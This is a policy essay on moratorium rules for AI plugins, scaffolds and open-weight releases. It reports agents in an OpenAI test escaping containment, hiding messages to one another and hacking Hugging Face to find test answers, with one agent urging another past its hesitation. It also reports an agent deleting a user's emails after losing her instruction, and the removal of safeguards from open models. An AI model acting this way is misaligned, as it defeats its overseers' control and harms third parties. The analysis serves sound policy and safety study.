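
These numbers are a good reason to check plugins, but they measure flaws, not attacks, and they don't show that plugins are worse than other young software. Most of the fixes are ordinary security work, such as better code and quicker repairs, which a government could require without a moratorium. The flaws matter to a moratorium mainly if an outsider could exploit them to take control of a very capable agent.

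Two findings do affect the choice of rule. A server's owner can change what a tool does after the user has approved it (security researchers call this a rug pull), so a single inspection isn't enough. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that heavily used servers attract attackers, while hardly anyone examines the obscure ones.

### Seven possible rules

Suppose a small company uses an agent to order its supplies. The agent runs on an approved model that its developer hosts, and it has a code runner for comparing prices and a payment account containing £20,000. The agent could make a bad payment, through its own mistake or because a seller's web page misled it. It could also use the code runner and the money for something far outside its job, such as renting computers to run more copies of itself. Most companies worry about the bad payment, but the risk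 of an agent expanding its own resources matters more for a moratorium.

**With no limit on plugins**, the company connects both tools and takes the risk. Its bank still checks for fraud, and the model's provider can still set conditions of use. This is roughly how things work now, and it is tolerable for most companies. The main fault is that nobody outside the company would learn about a dangerous setup until it had done some damage.

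Under an **approved list**, an official or the provider checks each plugin before anyone can connect it. A bank's payment plugin would pass, and so would the code runner, because programmers use one routinely. The purchasing agent, which uses both, would therefore be legal without changes, and it could use the code runner to write tools that are not on the list. A list helps against careless or malicious plugins, provided somebody checks every update. It does little about two plugins that are safe separately but dangerous together, and it would delay small developers more than large ones.

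The company could set permissions by type of action. Its agent could read any catalogue, but would need special permission to pay a new supplier or spend more than £200. Stein's categories could be a starting point for such a rule. Stein separates perception from action, and narrow tools, which do one thing, from general ones such as a web browser. Stein also rates the stakes from 0 to 100, using a US government database of occupations, and counts anything above 75 as high.

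The payment account is easy to classify, since it is a narrow tool for high-stakes actions. But the score reflects the occupation a tool supports, so a payment of £5 would count the same as one of £5,000. A usable rule would also need limits on amounts. The code runner is harder to classify because its stakes depend on the code it runs. A regulator could classify it by what it can access. If it runs in a sealed environment, it can compare prices and do little else. With an internet connection, it could do most of what a programmer with the same passwords could.

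With human confirmation, a person approves each payment. This works well for a company that places ten orders a day, but people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. It also matters where the check is, because an instruction given to the agent can be lost. In February 2026, according to Dataconomy, a user named Summer Yue told an agent to suggest changes to her email but not to make any without permission. The agent obeyed for several weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to a much larger one, a technical process removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting her messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

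Yue's rule was only text that the model read, and scaffolds sometimes drop text during a long task. A confirmation step in the bank's software would not disappear, so the purchasing company should put the check there. The company would still have no protection against harmful code that doesn't involve a payment.

**Re-evaluation after major extensions.** This rule would require a system to be tested again when it gains a major new tool. The model's developer should run these tests for all its customers, because otherwise thousands of similar companies would have to commission nearly identical ones. Defining "major" is harder. A payment account changes what an agent can reach but is a very common tool, while a new way of managing memory might look minor but greatly increase what the model can do. A better trigger would be evidence, whoever finds it, that some new combination has raised the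 model's results on tests of dangerous abilities.

This is the only one of the seven rules that deals directly with permitted models becoming prohibited systems. But a bad result comes too late if the developer has already published the weights.

**Limits on unattended operation.** The agent has to stop after a set time until a person restarts it. Stein points out that an agent's independence depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it has. For example, the same coding agent can ask before each step or run with its permission checks switched off. A time limit would reduce the harm from some mistakes, but the agent could still spend the whole £20,000 in a minute. A company could also evade the limit by running many agents at once, since a hundred agents working for an hour may do as much as one working for a hundred hours. Limiting the number of payments or the total amount spent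 would be safer than limiting hours.

**Liability could fall on whoever connects the tool.** The company would pay for any damage, so it would have a reason to keep less money in the account and to seal off the code runner. But it may not be able to pay for a very large loss, and it knows much less about the model's weaknesses than the developer does. As a stopgap, Manheim suggested joint and several liability for the developer, the application provider and the user. An injured party could then claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies would have a reason to help write clearer rules. Developers would probably respond by refusing plugins from anyone they didn't know, which would create private approved lists.

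Spending limits at the bank, a sealed code runner and liability would deal with most of the risk from the purchasing agent, and none of these requires an official to approve plugins. So a moratorium would do better to allow arbitrary plugins in general, but decide whether to permit a model on the assumption that people will give it effective plugins. Services that can do serious damage quickly, such as large payments, can have their own checks for requests from both people and agents.

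Supporters of restriction might object that this relies heavily on tests, which can miss what later tools will add. This is a real weakness, but a plugin office would have to run similar tests on a huge number of tools.

### How the draft treaty treats plugins and scaffolds

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft treaty, from November 2025, would prohibit large training runs and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. It defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include post-training, but leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". Connecting a plugin or writing a scaffold doesn't change parameters either, so both seem to fall outside the definition.

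In their stricter notes on restricted research, Scher and colleagues say that a ban would need to cover improvements in the algorithms used for inference as well as training. The treaty article mentions better training methods but not better inference methods. However, it only lists what restricted research "includes", so inference research might still be covered.

A company could therefore be free to use an existing scaffold but forbidden to invent a much better one. The scaffold that Zeng's team built for the ARC-AGI-3 games is a plausible borderline case, because it greatly raised a model's score without changing any weights. The draft would restrict the work only if it materially advanced progress towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify. A Research Controls division would decide such cases.

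Scher and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for treating using and inventing differently. They say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through everyday operation. They add that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe during inference, governments would have to control inference too. Their leniency towards plugins and scaffolds therefore depends on how capable the permitted models are, and companies have released much stronger models since then.

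### How the European Union treats modified models

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under the broad principle in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one if the new version differs significantly from the original in how general it is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. Systemic risk means the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models.

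The numerical test is much narrower, covering only modifications that use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the person making the change can't find out or estimate the original figure, under the guidelines the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The test counts only training compute, and adding a plugin uses none, so a plugin could never meet it. Even training a model to use tools would normally use far too little to meet it. Teaching Toolformer to use its five tools took less than a thousandth of the original model's training compute, although on some tasks the tools helped as much as a far larger training run would have.

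The European Commission's guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and that the approach may change. Its *General FAQ* says the threshold is high enough that most fine-tuning won't make anyone a provider, and presents this as a way to support innovation. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A court could in theory give more weight to the broad principle than to the numerical threshold, but the principle still refers to modifying a model, and a plugin arguably leaves the model unchanged.

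The one-third test also applies only to parties other than the original provider. As Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains, further training by the original provider always counts as part of the same model's life. The original provider's existing duties therefore continue.

The EU takes account of plugins in those duties. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that their risk assessments should cover the computing power available at inference and any other software into which they can reasonably foresee people integrating the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the code's testing requirements oblige signatories to try to bring out a model's full abilities, by means such as scaffolding and tools,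 and to match what people who might misuse the model could achieve.

The EU makes the model's developer think about plugins in advance and mostly leaves plugin authors alone. A company that builds a product around the model may have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems. This division is sensible because a developer can test one model for millions of users. But it depends heavily on what a developer can "reasonably" foresee, which may not include a scaffold invented a year later. The code is also voluntary, though developers who don't sign it have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

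### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet, but it let them use an internal service for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another through this service. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that there were more than a thousand agents.

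The agents obtained some private data and gained control of several of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

A rule against arbitrary plugins would almost certainly not have prevented this. There was no plugin from an unknown developer, and OpenAI had not released the main model to anyone. A law about what customers may connect to a public product wouldn't have applied to an internal test. Even a strict approved list would probably have included the software service, since programmers routinely need such services. OpenAI had approved it for a limited purpose, and the agents found other uses for it.

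Requiring a person to confirm each action would have been impractical at this scale. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Confirming them at ten seconds each would have taken one person 49 hours, and there were more actions outside Hugging Face's systems. The agents also didn't reliably restrain each other. One recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

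Limits on unattended operation might have helped if they had covered internal tests. The agents had started leaving messages in May, and nearly all the tasks they discussed during the incident were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. A rule that stopped an agent after a set number of failed attempts would have removed some of the pressure to look for answers elsewhere. Human review alone might not have been enough. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages, along with forbidden internet access, in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the team's findings were.

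Stout blames the incident on poor laboratory security and says AI companies should show they can contain their own agents before asking governments to restrict open models. A supporter of a moratorium can accept all of Stout's facts and still argue that a model able to do this was too capable to build under existing safeguards. Both views are reasonable, but neither makes a good case for limiting plugins. If a model can use a routine service to escape containment, regulators should look first at the model and the security around it.

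Lawmakers have moved in that direction. On 23 July, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their AI systems. Sanders also cited the incident in September when he announced his superintelligence bill.

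## What changes when a model's weights are published?

A company that hosts a model can refuse a plugin or close an account. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the company's involvement.

### The powers a developer gives up

A developer that hosts its model can check requests and answers, often with a smaller model, called a classifier, that screens for signs of misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer permanently loses this power, and the others in the table below, when it releases the weights.

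| Power | With a hosted model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can check requests and answers | The developer sees nothing by default |
| Refuse a user | It can close the account | Anyone with a copy can keep using it |
| Fix a weakness | It can update the model for everyone at once | It can publish a better version, but people can keep the old one |
| Withdraw the model | It can switch the model off | It can only stop offering new downloads |

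People keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) for hosted models, but a developer that learns of one can block it for all its customers.

Publication also leaves some control with other companies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can run open weights on their own machines, on a general cloud service or through a company that specialises in hosting models. A specialised host knows which models its customers use, so a developer could ask it to watch for misuse, but nobody can do this for a model on a private machine.

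### Why nobody can reverse a release

People can copy weights like any other file. Reflection AI's Beam, released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Reflection AI could delete its download page and ask other websites to take the weights down, but it couldn't find the copies people already have.

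Limiting who may download a model doesn't help much either. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 1, from March 2023. Meta restricted who could use it, but such restrictions are hard to enforce, and people can pass weights on through file-sharing networks that no single company controls.

Someone who steals weights from a developer's servers can run, alter and copy the model as freely as if the weights had been published, and the developer can't monitor or recall it. Keeping weights private therefore preserves a developer's powers only while its security holds. Unlike publication, though, theft may give an attacker the model without giving it to researchers or defenders, because a thief has good reason to keep the weights secret.

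*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists other ways to get around a developer's refusal to publish a model's weights. A competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers (distillation). Others can buy access through intermediaries or wait for a similar model from another country.

Running a large model also takes hardware as well as the weights. Commey notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. Few small organisations have that many. But the hardware needed to match a given model's abilities soon shrinks. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that in August 2025, models that could run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year earlier or less.

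### How dangerous can someone make a downloaded model?

A developer that tests only the version it plans to release will miss part of the risk, because other people can train that version further. OpenAI tried to measure the risk from further training before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to its "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model at the "High" level in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

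In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its other abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

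The biology version improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

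The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. On professional-level puzzles, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of security skill. This is reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about later models, since developers are working hard to fix these faults in agents.

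OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after its internal safety group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in any area tested. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

The experiment probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Wallace and colleagues gave their own model special training but not the competing open models, which might also have become more dangerous with it. The experiment may also understate how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because the training sets were small and the scaffolds simple. Better scaffolds have since produced very large gains on some tasks with no change to the weights. The possible understatement matters more for a moratorium, because its supporters care about what the worst user could eventually do.

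### Can a developer leave out the dangerous knowledge?

Training a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A developer could instead keep that knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI did a little of this for gpt-oss by roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. This made no visible difference, as gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

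O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed much more. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for technical terms connected with biological threats. It passed more than 90% of the documents without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the rest and removed those it judged too close to the subject. In the strictest version, the team skipped this stage and removed every document that the program had flagged.

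The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The team tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They first had to fix the test, because a model could have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions by always choosing the longest answer. On a harder version, in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge had not suffered.

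The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, but the models remained resistant. Other researchers had needed at most several hundred steps to overcome earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training run. Some of these safeguards also stopped working after ordinary training on unrelated text, whereas the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge after such training.

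The filter did much less when someone supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, which the filtered models could easily use. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied text.

A search plugin could therefore return some of the knowledge that a developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find such text with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That is true of simple facts, but less reassuring if a strong model can explain the text, combine it with other sources and correct the reader's mistakes.

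The models in this experiment were also small, and the tests measured their knowledge rather than their ability to carry out tasks. Filtering may be harder for hacking, since much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. So data filtering is promising for certain kinds of biological knowledge, but nobody has shown that it would make a very capable open model safe.

Safeguards added later have a worse record. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and the defences largely failed. It also cites earlier research in which developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands of training steps, but outside testers overcame them within several hundred. O'Brien's team tested its own defence unusually hard, but it would still be worth having outsiders repeat the work.

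Removing safeguards may also take less expertise than it used to. The research organisation GovAI found that coding agents made it easier to get past the safeguards on Evo-2, an open biology model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* rates the risk from Evo-2 itself as probably low, because other public biology models already outperform it.

### Marginal risk

GovAI's reasoning about Evo-2 uses the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, the web and other existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed it as the right measure in 2024. If an open model gives someone a fact that is also on Wikipedia, its release adds very little risk, however alarming the answer looks.

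They set out six steps for judging any particular misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

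Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left steps incomplete. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers and defenders already had good tools for this. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without a person's consent. Open image models let people without expertise make such images of a specific person, and users can easily get round the safeguards.

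The method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also left out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative. Many supporters of a moratorium worry most about those scenarios, so they have reason not to treat the 2024 findings as an answer to their case.

#### Whose risk?

The marginal effect of a release depends on who gets the model. Commey gives a simple formula for this. Suppose a group without access to a model finds an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that it has one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If the model is worth *q* to the group, publishing it adds

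*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to what the group could expect to have by then. In Commey's baseline example, well-resourced attackers have a λ of 0.95 and ordinary defenders a λ of 0.70. After one year, publication has added 39% of the model's value for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Casual attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute, gain nearly all of it.

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but they show how both sides of the dispute can be partly right. Withholding a model may delay a small hospital's security team more than a foreign intelligence agency, but it may also keep the model from thousands of people who would misuse it if it were easy to get. Better protection against theft would make withholding more useful by lowering the rate for well-resourced attackers, although they would still have other routes.

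### What the evaluations of 2026 found

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to tools and that stronger models would not dramatically favour attackers. Evaluators now have much more evidence about what open models can do in cybersecurity.

AISI tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where they have to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, reached step 11.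 The best closed models averaged 28.5 steps.

Kimi K3 was still clearly weaker than the best closed models at developing attacks on the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It never gained the most serious kind of control in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. The simulated network was also easier than a well-defended real one, because it had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the models began with access to it. Even so, the two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. A year earlier, in OpenAI's experiment on different simulated networks, no model had completed any of them without hints.

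Epoch AI's October 2026 study tested something closer to a practical attack. Developers of the Firefox browser can publish the code for a security fix some time before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, another open model from Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Human experts could already do this, but the low cost gives defenders a strong reason to deliver updates sooner.

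The evidence since 2025 changes the 2024 answer for cybersecurity. Open models can now give an unskilled person help that a web search can't. How much they add beyond closed models depends on whether the companies hosting the closed models would notice and stop an attacker. The difference is probably real but hard to measure. Open models have remained only months behind the best closed ones in most recent comparisons.

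#### Biology

The biological evidence is less clear. When SecureBio launched its public dashboard, it reported that frontier models scored above human experts on tests relevant to biosecurity. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated people towards biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues had cited two studies in which language models gave people little more of the necessary information than the internet did. Those studies used much older models, but a high score on a written test doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work.

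Refusals give only limited protection. They may put off a casual attacker, but a determined one who has the weights can remove them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found no refusals on any of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two sets of results may differ because the testers worded their tasks differently.

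#### A baseline that moves

Developers have continued to publish weights after judging the added risk small. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assessed a coding model under Meta's safety framework and concluded that its release was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons. Reflection AI tested whether Beam helped people more than a comparable open model did and found no gain.

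Comparing each new model only with the best existing open model can understate how much risk has grown over several releases. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the previous best on a 100-point test of some dangerous skill. Each can honestly say that its release added little, but together they have raised the best open model's score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in 2025 and recommended considering absolute risk as well. A developer could do this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with the web alone.

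The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. It also notes that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm people will eventually do with the model, since they may train it further.

### What people gain from open weights

Some safety research needs the weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, study how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, which they can't do by reading its answers. AISI says some of its work on model transparency requires weights. Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies often retire hosted models. *TamperBench* could compare 21 models because their developers had published them, and O'Brien's team released its models so that others could study the effects of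 filtering.

Some research requires a model's training data as well as its weights. For example, a researcher trying to find out where a model learned a bias needs the data, which most developers of open models don't publish.

Outsiders can also check a developer's claims. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The model's developer, Z.ai, had described its coding ability as roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private software test, which the model could not have seen during training, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Governments can get similar access to closed models if the developers cooperate, as some did when they switched off safeguards for CAISI's capability tests. A university laboratory would usually find that harder to arrange.

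Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company, and no provider can change the model or withdraw it without warning. But the hospital needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it, and becomes responsible for security.

Open models can also be much cheaper than closed ones. AISI estimates that one long run on The Last Ones, at advertised prices, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest was also the least capable of these, and a user who runs a model privately has to pay for the computers. Still, a school or small company might be able to afford an open model but not a closed one, and criminals benefit from the same prices.

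Defenders sometimes need a model that a provider can't switch off or restrict. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its security staff wanted AI to help analyse the attack. Commey recounts that hosted models refused because their safeguards treated the real attack commands in the records as harmful. The staff then finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the records inside the company.

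This is good evidence that a provider's safeguards can obstruct legitimate security work, but it doesn't show that weights have to be public. Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency service to responders whose identity they have checked, or that an organisation could keep an approved model with unpublished weights on its own computers. Either would have helped Hugging Face if arranged beforehand, but small organisations without such arrangements would still depend on public weights.

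### Which effects grow with capability?

A developer cannot recall published weights, whether the model is weak or strong. This matters much more with a strong model, because its users can do more harm and the developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release. If a model could act against the wishes of the people running it, being able to shut down every copy might be extremely valuable.

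Privacy and control over updates depend much less on capability. An older open model may be good enough to summarise a hospital's records, for example. A stronger model extends these benefits to harder work, but the hospital keeps them even if nobody publishes the newest one.

Some research doesn't need the weights of the strongest models. O'Brien and colleagues learned a good deal from models with 6.9 billion parameters, and much interpretability work can also use small models. But some behaviour may appear only in the strongest models, and researchers can't study its causes properly without access to those models' weights.

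Defensive uses grow with capability, since a model that is better at finding flaws can help people fix more of them. Whether they grow as fast as the harm is uncertain. A fix protects nobody until someone has tested it and users have installed it, and an attacker may need only one out-of-date machine. In biology the delay could be much longer, because a new vaccine takes far more work to make and distribute than a software update.

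## Should a moratorium prohibit releasing open weights?

Proposals to restrict open weights tend to target the most capable models, since older open models already meet many everyday needs. Depending on the proposal, a developer would have to keep the weights private, delay releasing them, share them only with approved users, or have the model tested before release. Other people want no restriction at all.

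### From a ban to no restriction

The simplest rule is a ban on releasing the weights of models above some threshold of size or ability. Its supporters can point out that officials can later lift a mistaken ban but can't reverse a mistaken release. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes further. It would prohibit anyone from training models above a certain size, so there would be no stronger models to release.

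The main objection to a ban is that it leaves the best models with a few companies and the governments that can give those companies orders. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could only comply in time by disabling them for all customers. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, objected in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that officials had published no threshold or technical finding and had given nobody a way to contest the order. People who have downloaded a model can't suddenly lose access to it, which is a good argument for open weights even if everyone involved means well.

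Supporters of a ban can answer that an older open model would protect most people against such a shutdown. Scher and colleagues also argue that the race to superintelligence is the greater danger, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. Open weights wouldn't reliably prevent that, since developers choose what to publish. But banning only publication, while letting companies build stronger models in private, would probably concentrate power further. Someone who worries about both dangers has reason to support limits on training as well.

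A milder rule would delay the release of a model's weights until the model was, say, a year behind the best closed one. By then, customers using the hosted model would have found many of its dangerous uses, and defenders would have had time to prepare. Some companies already wait briefly. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the existing gap between closed and open models as advance notice of what will soon be available without a developer's protections.

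However, a delay alone does not work well under a moratorium. If the moratorium stops closed models from improving, every permitted model becomes old enough to publish a year later. If closed models keep improving, the year-old models may eventually be too dangerous to publish. So a moratorium also needs a fixed limit on which models can be published.

Vetted access lets selected defenders use a model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, a hacking-capable model that it withheld from general release. The Firefox team used it to find and fix 271 bugs in one version of the browser, without needing the weights. The drawback is that somebody has to choose who gets access. Mozilla is easy to vet, but a volunteer who maintains one small, widely used program may not be. If the chosen users get the weights, a single leak makes the model public.

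Release after testing would allow a developer to publish any model that evaluators judged safe enough. Its advantage is that it would permit large but harmless models. Since the tests can't cover future tools and scaffolds, evaluators would need to leave a safety margin. They would also have to test an altered version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Opponents of any restriction emphasise what people build when they don't need permission. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster making speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers using a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. These examples are strong arguments against requiring a licence for every open model, but they give less support to letting developers publish the most capable ones, because a model that fits on a phone would be below any likely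 threshold.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from investing in better ones. Stout replies that free software such as Linux didn't stop companies from making money elsewhere in computing, and that banning open weights would protect a few American firms from competition. OpenAI competes with free models, so it has an interest in the answer. But if Ball is right, supporters of a moratorium have a reason to hesitate, because banning open weights without restricting training could make frontier development more profitable and therefore faster.

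### How far behind are open models?

The value of a ban depends partly on how soon open models match closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the day each major open model's weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general tests.

| Open model | Weights published | Days behind at publication |
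|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These five show no steady trend. The gap also widens after each release until a better open model appears. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the world, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

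In cybersecurity the gap is longer. In October 2026, Barry compared models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It later found that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, which suggests a gap of about five months.

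These figures are approximate. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests for models from different years, because each test reflects the time when it was made. Once most models score near the maximum, for example, a test can no longer show how far apart they are. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The public therefore probably waits longer than three months to download a model with an ability that a company already has. Governments would benefit from that extra time only if companies told them about their private models.

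### What would a ban by one country buy?

If the United States had banned the publication of strong weights a year earlier and nothing else had changed, Amazon couldn't have published Ergo. But the best open model on 3 December would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, so by Raschka's measure the ban would have gained no time.

If China had imposed the ban instead, Ergo would have been the best open model, and the gap would have been 177 days, a gain of 84 days. This estimate covers only a single point in time, and it assumes that Amazon would have built the same model without learning anything from Chinese releases.

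A ban on releasing open weights would probably gain more time if both the United States and China adopted it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if both countries stopped AI development, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expected a halt by the United States alone to gain about six months. Their estimates are about building models rather than publishing them, but the same few countries lead in both.

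An American moratorium on training would have a similar problem. Chinese developers could reach the level at which American companies had stopped, publish the weights and keep going. This might take them longer than the measured gap suggests if they rely heavily on copying American models, because they would have no newer ones to copy. Nobody knows how large this effect would be.

A delay of a few months can help cybersecurity if people use it to fix software. According to Krikorian, Anthropic had counted 1,596 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped disclose in 281 open-source projects by late May 2026. Maintainers had fixed 97 of them, about 6%. Krikorian takes this as a reason to give defenders more access to strong models. But he also says the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and repair flaws, so neither more access nor more delay will help much unless somebody pays for repairs.

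The need is becoming more urgent. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) followed a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". Lambert thought AI's cyber risks began to materialise with this wave, but he took reports of overworked security staff as a sign that people were responding. The disclosures don't show how much open models in particular contributed.

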